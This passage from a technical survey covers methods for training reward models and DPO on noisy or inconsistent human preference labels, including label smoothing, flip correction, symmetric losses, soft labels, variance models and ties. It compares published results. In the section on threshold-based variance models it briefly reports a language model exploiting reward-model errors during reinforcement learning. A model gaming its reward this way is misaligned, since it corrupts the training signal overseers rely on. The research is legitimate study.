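Smoothing stops a single label from pushing the gap beyond 1.39 at ε = 0.2, or 2.20 at ε = 0.1. This is useful even if raters never slip, because one label is weak evidence for a very large gap. Smoothing is therefore better understood as a limit on overconfidence, set by ε, than as a correction for errors. One drawback is that the limit is the same for close and obvious pairs, which pair-specific targets can avoid.

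### Choosing the flip rate

The theory assumes that the developer knows ε. For real data, Chowdhury and colleagues tried values of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless (HH) dataset, a standard collection of human preferences. They measured how often the trained model scored the chosen response higher than the rejected one on part of the test set, and 0.1 did best.

That is a reasonable way to choose a training setting but a poor way to measure how often raters slip. The test labels contain slips too, so a model that agrees with raters' real choices in a fraction a of pairs will match, on average, (1 − ε)a + ε(1 − a) of the test labels. A more accurate model therefore still matches more of them on average. But accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so a model whose score gaps are ten times too wide gets the same accuracy as one whose gaps are right. The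 average log loss on test labels does depend on the size of the gaps, but it is lowest for a model that predicts the shares with slips included, so it favours making no correction.

Overestimating the flip rate is more dangerous than underestimating it. In the earlier example, a real choice probability of 0.9 and a flip rate of 0.1 meant that 82% of labels favoured A. Ordinary training would give a reward gap of 1.52 instead of the correct 2.20. A developer who assumes a flip rate of 0.05 gets a gap of 1.78, which corrects part of the error. One who assumes 0.2 gets a target probability of 1.03, and because no probability can exceed 1, the gap grows without limit.

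### Retest disagreement counts close calls as errors

The agreement rate in a retest is not enough to determine ε. If raters have a firm preference about every pair, 68% agreement implies an ε of 20%. But a rater who never slips and has a real choice probability of 0.8 also agrees with herself 68% of the time. Her labels need no correction, and the right reward gap is 1.39. If the developer sets ε to 0.2 anyway, the corrected target is (0.8 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 1, which corresponds to an infinite gap.

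The model has then counted the same variation twice. The sigmoid in the Bradley-Terry formula already accounts for it as closeness between the responses, and the correction removes it again as error. With both kinds of variation present, retest agreement for a pair is

agreement = ½ + ½ (1 − 2ε)² (2p − 1)².

A retest can recover only the product of the two factors. Agreement of 68% fits equally well with a 20% flip rate and a firm preference (p = 1), a 10% flip rate and p = 0.875, or no flips and p = 0.8. In all three cases 80% of the labels favor A, but the correct reward gaps are infinite, 1.95 and 1.39, respectively.

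Averaging over a mixed dataset does not remove the error. Suppose a dataset contains three equally common types of pair, with real choice probabilities of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.95, and the raters never slip. Average agreement is 70%, and a developer who attributed all disagreement to slips would infer a flip rate of about 18%. Correcting for these nonexistent slips widens the reward gap from 0.41 to 0.65 for the closest pairs and from 1.39 to 3.56 for the middle group. For the clearest pairs, the correction leaves no finite gap.

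Pairs with an undisputed answer give a better estimate of ε. If one response answers the question and the other is gibberish, a vote for the gibberish is almost certainly a slip. Raters probably slip less on these pairs than on pairs of long, competent answers, so this method is likely to underestimate ε, which is safer than overestimating it.

### A separate flip rate for each pair

Pairs are unlikely to all have the same flip rate. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) estimates a separate rate for each pair. Its method, FA-DPO, uses a small logistic regression to predict the flip probability from the lengths of the two responses, how predictable their text is to the language model, and the model's current rewards for them. The idea is that long or convoluted responses tire people, and that a small reward gap suggests a difficult comparison. Training alternates between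 updating this regression and updating the language model.

FA-DPO puts the predicted flip rate ε into the exact loss, −log[(1 − ε)σ(gap) + εσ(−gap)]. In the long run, this loss gives the same choice probability as noise correction wherever that probability lies between 0 and 1, but a surprising label has much less effect on training. Suppose the model gives a 98% probability that the rater prefers B, and the label favours A. Noise correction produces a large gradient towards A, whereas the exact loss produces a very small one because the label is probably a flip. With the exact loss, the gradient is zero if the predicted flip rate is 0.5, and training favours the response the label rejected if the rate is above 0.5.

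Reversing labels is powerful but risky, because the regression uses only features such as length and learns which labels are unreliable by comparing them with the model's predictions. Xu and colleagues prove that the estimated flip rates converge quickly if the model already predicts real preferences correctly, but that is the goal of training. In practice, they address this by training the regression first, during a warm-up period. In one experiment on the HH_Golden dataset with 20% of labels flipped, the warm-up raised accuracy from 85% to 99%.

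The method also ignores a pair when the rater is indifferent, because the flip rate is then 0.5. Ideally, the rater's label would push the two responses' scores together.

### Losses that do not need a flip rate

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, avoid estimating ε. A loss ℓ is symmetric if ℓ(gap) + ℓ(−gap) is the same constant K for every gap. One example is the sigmoid loss, ℓ(gap) = σ(−gap), where K = 1. If labels flip at rate ε, the average loss becomes

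(1 − ε)ℓ(gap) + εℓ(−gap) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(gap) + εK.

Flips multiply the loss by a positive number and add a constant. Neither change moves the minimum, so in theory the developer can ignore the flips without knowing how common they are.

The developer gives up information about the size of the gaps between rewards. If A wins 51% of the labels, the sigmoid loss is lowest at an infinite gap, just as it is when A wins 99%. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that symmetric losses preserve the ranking of responses but not the reward values. They prove that a correct ranking is enough for the trained language model to earn a higher average reward than the reference model. This is a fairly weak guarantee, since a developer also wants to know when a small gain in quality isn't worth a large drift from the reference model.

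They also show that a one-sided bias can be equivalent to ordinary random flips, because swapping two responses reverses the label. This works for a rater who favours the left-hand response, if the software shuffles the order. Their motivating example is a rater who favours GPT-4's answers regardless of quality, and if the reward model can also recognise GPT-4's style, the equivalence should not hold for her. Suppose she really prefers GPT-4's answer to a prompt 40% of the time, and wrongly reports preferring it in 40% of the remaining cases. GPT-4 then wins 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 64% of the labels, and a reward model trained with a symmetric loss will rank its answer first.

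ROPO (robust preference optimization) mixes the sigmoid loss with the ordinary one. The ordinary part retains some information about the strength of preferences, while the sigmoid part reduces the influence of labels that contradict a confident prediction. According to Nishimori and colleagues, the full method also filters out suspicious pairs and uses rejection sampling, which generates candidate responses and keeps only some of them.

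Dr. DPO is based on distributionally robust optimisation, a family of methods for training models that still work if the data differ somewhat from what the developer expected. *CompassDPO* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a conservative objective that reduces sensitivity to pairs with high losses. Once the model has learned the general pattern, a flipped label on an obvious pair produces a high loss, so limiting the influence of such pairs limits the harm from flips.

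The next table compares how strongly a single label pushes the gap towards its recorded winner under each loss. The columns give the probability the model already assigns to that winner. The three losses that need a flip rate use ε = 0.2.

| Loss | 2% | 50% | 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Label smoothing | 0.78 | 0.30 | −0.18 |
| Noise correction | 1.31 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
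| Exact random-flip loss | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Sigmoid | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.02 |

A label that contradicts a confident model has a large effect under the first three losses and almost none under the last two. Ignoring such labels is sensible if the model is usually right when it is confident. But if the model has learned a mistaken pattern, the last two losses ignore the labels that could correct it.

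### What happened when researchers flipped the labels

Early results favoured noise correction. In 2024, Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They kept only pairs whose classifier scores differed by more than 0.1, then flipped 40% of the labels at random. After 1,000 training steps, the average reward was 0.88 for ordinary DPO, 0.83 for conservative DPO (label smoothing) and 0.99 for robust DPO (noise correction). Robust DPO matched DPO trained on clean labels. When they trained a separate reward model first, the averages were 0.78 for the ordinary loss, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with correction.

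This test suits correction almost perfectly. The classifier always gives the same output for the same input, so every disagreement between labels and rewards is a flip, and the researchers chose the flip rate. Conservative DPO's poor result is also understandable, because flipping 40% of firm preferences already lowers the average target from 1 to 0.6, and smoothing with ε = 0.4 would lower it further to 0.52, where 0.5 means indifference.

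The same researchers also compared the methods on the HH dataset without artificial flips. With Llama-2-7B, ordinary DPO raised the win rate over the starting model by 46%, conservative DPO by 39% and robust DPO by 51%, as judged by GPT-4. Conservative DPO may have been at a disadvantage, because the researchers chose ε = 0.1 by testing robust DPO.

Nishimori and colleagues found that correction helped much less. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 20,000 pairs from HH and, separately, on 20,000 from UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-generated preferences. They used GPT-4o-mini to judge its responses against reference responses. They gave robust DPO the true rate of artificial flips.

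| Win rate (%) | HH, no flips | HH, 40% flips | UltraFeedback, no flips | UltraFeedback, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 84.5 | 79.6 | 60.3 | 55.5 |
| Conservative DPO | 84.3 | 79.7 | 60.2 | 54.4 |
| Robust DPO | 84.4 | 79.7 | 60.4 | 55.2 |
| ROPO's loss | 86.3 | 81.2 | 62.9 | 58.4 |
| Sigmoid loss | 85.8 | 82.1 | 63.3 | 60.7 |

Correction was no better than ordinary DPO, even with the true flip rate. One plausible reason is that training started from a gap of zero and lasted only one pass through the data. Near zero, correction and smoothing only multiply the ordinary push by a constant (1.67 and 0.6 respectively at ε = 0.2), and many training algorithms rescale their steps in a way that largely cancels it. The losses would differ much more after the gaps had grown. The sigmoid loss did better at every flip rate, but it was already ahead on UltraFeedback before any labels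 were flipped, so flips don't explain all of its advantage.

The rate of artificial flips can also differ from the rate of errors. If 10% of the original labels were wrong, flipping 20% of all labels at random would leave 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26% of them wrong.

Xu and colleagues tested flips that depend on the pair. They used a randomly initialised model to assign each pair a flip probability based on the features described earlier, then reversed every label whose probability reached 0.8. Using Pythia-1B, a small open language model, they measured how often each method correctly ranked the responses in clean UltraFeedback test pairs. With 40% of training labels flipped, ordinary DPO scored 52%, conservative DPO 54%, robust DPO 48% and FA-DPO 71%. On HH_Golden, FA-DPO scored 99% and no other method scored above 62%.

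These results show that a uniform flip rate can be a bad assumption, but they probably overstate how well FA-DPO works. The flips follow a logistic regression on features of the responses, which is the same kind of model FA-DPO uses to detect them. Xu and colleagues made the test harder by giving FA-DPO only the length features, but length helped determine the flips. Methods with a single flip rate below one half could not detect a region of pairs in which every label was wrong. When the researchers left the UltraFeedback labels unchanged, FA-DPO was more accurate than ordinary DPO (73% against 68%), but its responses won no more often (66.9% against 67.0%).

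The 2026 comparison by Liu and colleagues includes Dr. DPO and a new method, CompassDPO. After the first 30% of training, CompassDPO finds the pairs in each batch whose labels most strongly contradict the model, and partly reverses a few of those labels. It also reduces the highest losses in the batch. The researchers trained Pythia-2.8B on about 27,000 safety comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, a human preference dataset, after flipping up to 30% of the labels at random. The model's win rate, the share of test prompts for which GPT-4.1 mini judged its response safer than the one raters had chosen, was 40.2% before preference training.

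| Win rate (%) by share of labels flipped | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | Improvement lost at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 44.2 | 45.1 | 43.2 | 41.8 | 60% |
| Conservative DPO | 45.3 | 44.4 | 43.9 | 42.7 | 50% |
| Robust DPO | 46.5 | 46.3 | 44.1 | 43.0 | 56% |
| Dr. DPO | 57.4 | 56.6 | 54.8 | 52.9 | 26% |
| CompassDPO | 59.9 | 58.2 | 56.5 | 55.1 | 24% |

The last column divides each method's fall in win rate by its improvement without flips. On that measure, Dr. DPO and CompassDPO are clearly more robust than the other methods. They lost more percentage points (4.5 and 4.8, against 2.4 for ordinary DPO), but they had also improved much more without flips. Most of their lead existed before the researchers flipped any labels.

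Smoothing and correction made little difference. With about 3,000 test pairs, each win rate has a standard error of roughly 0.9 percentage points, so the gaps of about one point between the first three methods at 30% flips could be chance. Liu and colleagues used the settings recommended in the original papers, so robust DPO may have corrected for the wrong flip rate. Nishimori and colleagues avoided that problem and still found no benefit.

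### Artificial flips and human inconsistency

Nearly all of this evidence comes from labels that researchers flipped themselves. Such experiments show whether a method can withstand the noise it was designed for, or something close to it, but not whether people's contradictions have that form. A random flip is as likely to hit a choice between a correct answer and gibberish as a choice between two good summaries. Nishimori and colleagues observe that human raters are more likely to mislabel responses that resemble each other. Many of their contradictions would then be close calls, which a reward model should learn as small differences in reward rather than correct.

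The harm from inconsistent labels depends on which pairs they fall on. Randomly flipping 20% of labels marks many bad answers as better than good ones. If the same number of contradictions all came from nearly equal pairs, the conflicting labels would mainly affect pairs whose reward gaps should be small anyway. Ordinary training might then need little correction, even though retest agreement was no higher.

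Results on unaltered human labels are more relevant, but they are hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues also trained three larger models on the original PKU-SafeRLHF labels:

| Win rate (%), no artificial flips | Conservative DPO | Ordinary DPO | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 72.9 | 73.7 | 81.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 59.5 | 69.2 | 82.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.7 | 75.8 | 82.7 |

Robust DPO was well ahead each time, and conservative DPO came last, as in the 2024 experiment on HH. The noise reading predicts this order if the original labels contain many slips, but the losses also rank in this order by how strongly they push the model to fit each label, right or wrong. All three methods used the same learning rate and made one pass through the data, so robust DPO may have done better only because it separated safe responses from unsafe ones faster. Training ordinary DPO for longer, or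 with a larger learning rate, would help distinguish these explanations. If it then caught up with robust DPO, the results would give no reason to think the raters had slipped.

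## What do soft labels from repeated judgments add?

The corrections for flipped labels assume a flip rate, because the developer cannot measure it from a single label per pair. If raters instead judge each pair M times and pick A in k of those judgments, the developer can use the share k/M as a soft label. Seven wins in ten judgments, for example, give a target of 0.7. Label smoothing moves every target by the same amount, whereas with shares a close pair and an obvious pair can have different targets.

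### Shares, votes and majorities

Training on the share gives the same loss as training on every vote separately if each vote has a weight of 1/M, as with the ten copies of a pair described earlier. A developer who keeps all the votes therefore gains nothing by converting them to shares.

Majority voting changes the training signal because it gives a pair that split six to four the same target as a unanimous one. For a pair that split seven to three, the reward gap that minimises the loss rises from 0.85 to infinity.

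Shares and separate votes can still differ in how training proceeds. If each step uses one randomly chosen vote, the slope of the loss is right on average but varies from step to step, with a variance of q(1 − q), which is 0.21 for a 70% share and zero for a unanimous pair. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, prove the general version for any number of categories and test it on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs that many people had sorted into ten categories. The average log loss against people's answers was 0.505 with sampled votes, 0.510 with shares and 0.728 with majority labels. Accuracy was 87.0%, 86.9% and 85.7% respectively. Majority labels lowered accuracy only slightly but made the model much worse at predicting how divided people were.

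When the researchers simulated only five votes per image, sampled votes did slightly better than shares (0.560 against 0.586). The difference went the same way in all five training runs, but five runs are too few for it to survive a correction for the twelve comparisons. Reusing votes had a clearer effect: the loss was 0.669 when the researchers kept each image's sampled vote for 50 passes through the data before drawing another, compared with 0.503 when they drew a new vote on every pass. A preference dataset with one label per pair resembles the condition with reused votes, although preference training often makes only one pass, which leaves less time to memorise labels.

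### Three judgments are often unanimous by chance

When only a few votes are collected, the share favoring a response can be far from the real probability of choosing it. Suppose that probability is 0.7, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.85, and the developer collects three independent judgments.

| Votes for A | Chance | Target k/M | Reward gap | Target (k + 1)/(M + 2) | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
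| 3 | 34% | 1 | infinite | 0.8 | 1.39 |
| 2 | 44% | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.6 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 19% | 0.33 | −0.69 | 0.4 | −0.41 |
| 0 | 3% | 0 | −infinite | 0.2 | −1.39 |

In 37% of cases, the votes are unanimous, so the soft label is the same as an ordinary one. In 22% of cases, most votes favour B.

The fifth column adds one imaginary vote for each response. This gives the best estimate if the developer considers every choice probability from 0 to 1 equally likely before seeing any votes. With a single judgment, the formula gives a target of 2/3, which is label smoothing with ε = 1/3. With ten unanimous judgments, the target is 0.92, which allows a gap of 2.40. The limit on the gap therefore rises with the number of unanimous judgments, whereas constant smoothing keeps it fixed.

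The imaginary votes make the targets more accurate for close pairs but less accurate for clear ones. At a choice probability of 0.7, they reduce the target's root-mean-square error from 0.26 to 0.18. At 0.95, they increase it from 0.13 to 0.20. They also introduce a bias that does not average out. If a dataset contains thousands of similar pairs with a choice probability of 0.7 and three votes each, the raw shares average 0.70, so a network that generalises across the pairs can learn the right gap, whereas the adjusted targets average 0.62. The adjustment is therefore most useful when a network is likely to memorise individual pairs. A developer could choose the number of imaginary votes by testing which number best predicts a vote left out of the calculation.

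Sampling error affects evaluation too. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model's error against observed shares is a biased estimate of its error against the true ones. For squared error, sampling adds p(1 − p)/M on average, where p is the true share and M is the number of votes per pair. A model that correctly predicted 0.7 would still show an average squared error of 0.07 with three votes per pair, or 0.021 with ten.

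### More repeats or more pairs?

For learning general patterns, new pairs are usually a better use of a fixed budget. Suppose a developer wants to estimate how often raters prefer the shorter of two answers. Across the relevant pairs, the choice probability averages 0.6 and has a standard deviation of 0.2. With n pairs and M independent judgments of each, the variance of the estimate is

0.04/n + 0.20/(nM).

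The first term comes from the choice of pairs and the second from the votes. For a total of N = nM judgments, the variance is (0.04M + 0.20)/N, which is 0.24/N with one judgment per pair and 0.60/N with ten. The developer would need 2.5 times as many judgments in total to get the same precision with ten judgments per pair as with one.

In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained autoraters, which are language models that judge other models' responses, to write down the probability that one response is better than another. One version learned from 5,000 pairs with ten labels each and the other from 50,000 pairs with one label each. On new pairs, the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities was lower for the version trained on more pairs, at 0.076 against 0.097 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.089 against 0.114 for Qwen-2.5-7B.

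But the two versions also used different training methods. The first learned to reproduce a text containing the observed share. The second used reinforcement learning, with a reward that fell as the squared difference between its stated probability and the label grew. When the researchers used a logarithmic reward instead on the same 50,000 pairs, the errors were 0.093 and 0.119, so Qwen did slightly worse than with repeats. Training on both datasets by the same method would show how much the extra pairs matter.

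Repeated judgments are still needed to measure agreement, test predicted probabilities and investigate why a rater is inconsistent. A sensible compromise is to collect one judgment for most pairs and several for a random subset.

### A loss that leaves even splits alone

Having measured a share, a developer still has to decide what training should do with it. The general loss, which is a form of cross-entropy, pulls the predicted choice probability towards the share. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* proposes a different loss for DPO. It replaces the winner's probability with a weighted geometric average of both responses' probabilities, π(A)^q · π(B)^(1−q), and swaps the weights for the loser. When the loss takes the logarithm of the ratio, the effect is to multiply the reward gap by 2q − 1:

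−log σ((2q − 1) · gap).

The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the gap towards A. The ordinary loss treats A as the winner throughout. Negative numbers mean training narrows the gap.

| Share for A | Current gap | Ordinary loss | Cross-entropy with the share | Geometric loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.12 | −0.38 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 0.12 | −0.18 | 0.12 |
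| 0.95 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.95 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.13 |

The geometric loss and cross-entropy have the same gradient when the gap is zero, but they differ once a gap has opened. On an evenly split pair, cross-entropy moves the gap back to zero, while the geometric loss has no effect. If raters split evenly because two recipes are equally good, the geometric loss discards useful evidence that the gap should be zero. Discarding the split is reasonable if it arose because none of the raters can judge two legal arguments.

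The geometric loss does not recover the choice probability. For any share above 0.5, widening the gap always lowers the loss, so the share affects the speed of training but not its endpoint. If training adjusted each pair's gap separately, the gap for a pair with a 70% share would become larger than the gap for a unanimous pair once both reached about 3. Early stopping and shared network weights make this less likely in practice.

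The paper's experiments nevertheless favour the geometric loss. The researchers trained PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model, and measured how often its responses beat those of the larger PaLM 2-L. Plasma Plan contains plans for everyday tasks such as seeing a film.

| Win rate against PaLM 2-L (%) | Ordinary DPO | Cross-entropy with soft labels | Geometric loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 16.9 | 17.2 | 19.3 |
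| Anthropic Helpful | 86.2 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| Plasma Plan | 83.2 | 76.0 | 85.5 |
| Plasma Plan, without soft labels of 0.8 or more | 84.8 | 68.6 | 86.9 |

Cross-entropy did worst where moderate labels were most common, although it was the best of the three at predicting which response in a pair would win. The paper calls this a mismatch between modelling preferences and generating text. In its example, reward rises steadily across 100 possible actions, but the training data are partly concentrated on low-reward actions. The policy trained with cross-entropy chooses a low-reward action most often, because that action is common in the data.

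This example is weaker evidence against cross-entropy than it looks. The Bradley-Terry labels come from the true reward, and the policy multiplies each action's frequency in the data by exp(reward). A method that recovers the true reward will therefore leave some low-reward actions common, because the formula trades reward against drift from the data. A developer who wants higher rewards can reduce the drift penalty β without exaggerating anyone's preferences. The choice of β may also explain some of cross-entropy's deficit in the language-model experiments.

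PaLM 2-L, not people, supplied the soft labels in these experiments. Each label came from the probabilities the model gave to each response being the better one, so a label of 0.7 measured the model's confidence. PaLM 2-L also judged the final responses. When the researchers first labelled the existing datasets this way, most labels fell between 0.95 and 1, so they built new pairs of more closely matched responses. It remains an open question whether the same loss would perform best if the labels were shares of human votes.

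### Mild agreement or strong disagreement

If 70% of judgments favor A, the reward gap is 0.85 whether every rater mildly prefers A, or 70% strongly prefer A and 30% strongly prefer B. Giving everyone A does little harm in the first case, but in the second it gives 30% of people a response they like much less than B. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) notes that a Bradley-Terry model can express disagreement only by shrinking the gap, so the language model's training is the same in both cases.

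Halpern and colleagues replace the single score with an ensemble of reward models. Each model ranks responses A and B, and the share of models that prefer A should match the share of people who do, which they call pairwise calibration. The ensemble can have fewer models than there are people, because sampling 25 people's rankings at random would give an expected squared error of at most 0.01. Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally hard, so they add models one at a time, training each on the remaining error. A developer can then train a separate language model on each reward and show users several answers, choose the model that suits a particular user, or sample among the models.

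Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that the members of the ensemble need not correspond to real groups, because different mixes of preferences can produce the same vote shares. Their theory also assumes that every annotator has a fixed ranking. An ensemble could represent a wavering rater's different answers, but she would have no stable taste to determine which member to choose for her.

Another approach keeps one reward model but has it predict two numbers for each response, a mean reward μ and a standard deviation s. If individual rewards follow independent normal distributions, then

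P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. A difference in means of 0.52 with a combined standard deviation of 1 gives 70%, and so does a difference of 2.6 with a standard deviation of 5. The second pair is the one on which people strongly disagree.

The votes on a pair give one number, which can't determine two means and two standard deviations. Comparisons with other responses help, but Fang and colleagues point out that multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive constant would leave all the predictions unchanged.

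### Can a reward model predict disagreement?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined MultiPref, which has four human judgments per pair, and HelpSteer2, which has three to five. After excluding pairs on which everyone's preference was at most slight, they found that annotators favoured different responses in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. They read samples of these pairs and attributed most of the disagreement to taste or ambiguous prompts. Differences in length were a factor in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, while errors in the responses were a factor in 14% and 24%.

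This is good evidence that the splits are not all slips, but a split vote doesn't prove that people have different stable preferences. An annotator with the 68% retest agreement found in the three-day study would give conflicting answers on 56% to 59% of pairs if she judged each pair four times, depending on whether her inconsistency came from slips or from tossing a coin. The two datasets count disagreement differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but inconsistency within each annotator could account for many of the splits.

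An ordinary reward model trained on every vote did not learn which pairs were contested. On MultiPref, it gave the response it favoured an average probability of 0.67 on pairs where annotators agreed, and about the same on contested pairs. With majority labels, the average on agreed pairs was 0.79. The proof that training recovers the vote shares assumes plentiful data, but these models were trained on about 10,000 pairs and tested on new ones.

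Zhang and colleagues then trained a mean-and-variance model on the full range of annotations, including ties and the difference between slight and significant preferences. They used AUROC to measure how well it could identify strongly contested pairs. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random contested pair as more divisive than a random agreed one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
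|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all votes | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |

The new model detected some disagreement without losing accuracy, but 0.615 is a weak signal. Its standard error is roughly 0.04 because only about 55 of the 500 pairs in the MultiPref test were strongly contested. An earlier mean-and-variance method, which ignored ties and preference strength, was only 53.3% accurate on MultiPref, so the richer labels may matter as much as the variance.

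In May 2026, Fang and colleagues tried to set the scale of the means and variances with two extra labels for each response. One records whether the response's quality exceeds a low threshold, and the other whether it exceeds a high one. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and a response passes the first 84% of the time and the second 50% of the time. The mean must then be 1 and the standard deviation 2. The researchers trained several reward models from Llama-3.2-3B and tested them on the benchmarks RewardBench and PPE-P. Each cell gives accuracy and then the Brier score (the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities; lower is better).

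| Training method | MultiPref, tested on RewardBench | MultiPref, tested on PPE-P | HelpSteer3, tested on RewardBench | HelpSteer3, tested on PPE-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 75.9%, 0.194 | 57.1%, 0.295 | 77.7%, 0.178 | 60.3%, 0.285 |
| Bradley-Terry, soft labels | 71.7%, 0.209 | 59.3%, 0.236 | 79.4%, 0.169 | 60.9%, 0.267 |
| Mean and variance, soft labels | 73.2%, 0.201 | 57.7%, 0.242 | 78.7%, 0.168 | 60.3%, 0.264 |
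| Same, with thresholds (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) | 80.4%, 0.167 | 58.2%, 0.239 | 83.8%, 0.141 | 61.4%, 0.246 |

Soft labels beat majority labels in three of the four comparisons. They also did better when Fang and colleagues used the MultiPref reward models to train a language model by reinforcement learning. With majority labels, the language model exploited errors in the reward, so its responses soon scored lower on a separate reward model used to measure their quality. Soft-label Bradley-Terry avoided that rapid decline. Adding a variance without the thresholds did not consistently help.

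The gains from the thresholds are harder to interpret because those labels came from the scores of DeepSeek models or an existing reward model, not from human raters. The new method therefore had information that the others lacked, and a strong judge's scores for each response could improve accuracy even if the learned variance were useless. Each label also records only which side of a threshold the judge's score fell on, so the learned variance partly reflects how hard that score is to predict, which may have little to do with disagreement between people.

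Even an accurate variance would not measure the uncertainty in the reward model's estimate of the mean. *RewardUQ* (2026) separates randomness in the labels from uncertainty due to limited training data. Developers often estimate the latter by training several models and comparing their scores. More labels reduce this uncertainty but not the disagreement among annotators.

### Autoraters that predict vote shares

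An autorater that reads both responses together isn't limited to giving each response a single score, so it can predict all three majorities when people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Li and colleagues compared their trained autoraters with simpler ways of getting a probability from the same models. For Gemma, the untrained model's probabilities for "A" and "B" had a mean squared error of 0.116. Temperature scaling, which adjusts a single number to make all the probabilities more or less extreme, reduced the error to 0.084. That was better than training on ten-vote shares (0.097) but worse than reinforcement learning on single labels (0.076). For Qwen, the error was 0.178 for the untrained model, 0.117 with temperature scaling, 0.114 with training on ten-vote shares and 0.089 with reinforcement learning on single labels. Much of the initial error was overconfidence, which takes little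 computation to correct.

Reinforcement learning also made the autoraters less sensitive to the order of the responses. Gemma gave the same verdict in both orders for 89% of pairs, up from 80%, and Qwen for 90%, up from 65%.

The training and test votes came from Gemini-2.5-Flash, answering each time as a randomly chosen persona. The researchers also tested the autoraters on PandaLM, where three people had judged each of about 1,000 pairs. The trained Gemma agreed with the majority in 73% of cases, compared with 66% for GPT-4. But agreement with the majority doesn't show whether a prediction of 70% corresponds to 70% of human votes.

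### A soft label from one person

None of these experiments tests soft labels from one person's repeated answers. MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PandaLM combine judgments from different raters. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), MultiPref's four judgments come from two experts and two crowdworkers, drawn from a pool of 227 people. PersonalLLM, another dataset that Fang and colleagues used, replaces human raters with reward models.

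Repeated answers from one person are also less independent than answers from different people, because she may remember what she chose before. If memory creates a correlation of 0.3 between any two of her answers to the same pair, ten answers carry about as much information as 2.7 independent ones.

The meaning of her share depends on why she was inconsistent. If the inconsistency is noise, her slips pull the share towards 0.5. If she has a firm preference and slips 20% of the time, majority voting is better than using the share, since three judgments give the correct winner 90% of the time and five give it 94%. If her real preferences are probabilistic, the developer should instead correct the share for noise. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* suggests mixing expected flips into the share. Like label smoothing, this counts the slips twice if the votes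 already contain them.

If an annotator is indifferent between two responses, the share of her judgments favoring one of them approaches 0.5 as judgments accumulate, provided that the software shuffles the order of the responses. Training on that share with cross-entropy then gives the correct reward gap of zero. A share based on only a few judgments is unreliable. If she is equally likely to choose either response each time, three judgments will all agree 25% of the time.

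If an annotator constructs her preference while answering, the share of her judgments that favour A is an average over the ways the developer happened to ask the question. Suppose she always picks A under one wording and picks it 40% of the time under another. Using each wording for half of the judgments gives a soft label of 0.7 for A. Using the second wording for 90% of them gives 0.46, and the reward model would learn to favour B.

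## If the rater is indifferent, how should ties be trained on?

Suppose a rater thinks two recipes are equally good, but the form has only two buttons. She has to click one, so she may choose at random or always click the one on the left. Random clicks still average out to a reward gap of roughly zero, and so do left-hand clicks if the software shuffles the order. Without shuffling, always clicking left can create a large false gap. For example, suppose a developer always shows a new model's answer on the left, and raters are indifferent in half the pairs and evenly divided over the rest. The new model wins 75% of the labels, and a reward model that can detect its style will learn a gap of 1.10 in its favour.

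A tie button lets the rater report her indifference, but the developer then has to work out what she meant by it.

### Equally good, cannot tell or cannot compare

A rater might press the button because she understands both responses and would be just as happy with either. She might also press it because she can't tell which is better, like the rater without medical training faced with two answers about drug interactions. Or she might understand both responses but be unable to compare them. For example, if one reply to a grieving user is kinder and the other more candid, she may have no settled way of weighing kindness against candour.

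Small changes to the task can help distinguish these cases. If two recipes are equally good, correcting an obvious mistake in one should break the tie. A rater who can't weigh kindness against candour will probably still be stuck after someone fixes a typo in the kinder reply. A rater who can't judge the medical answers should be able to choose once she sees a pharmacist's notes.

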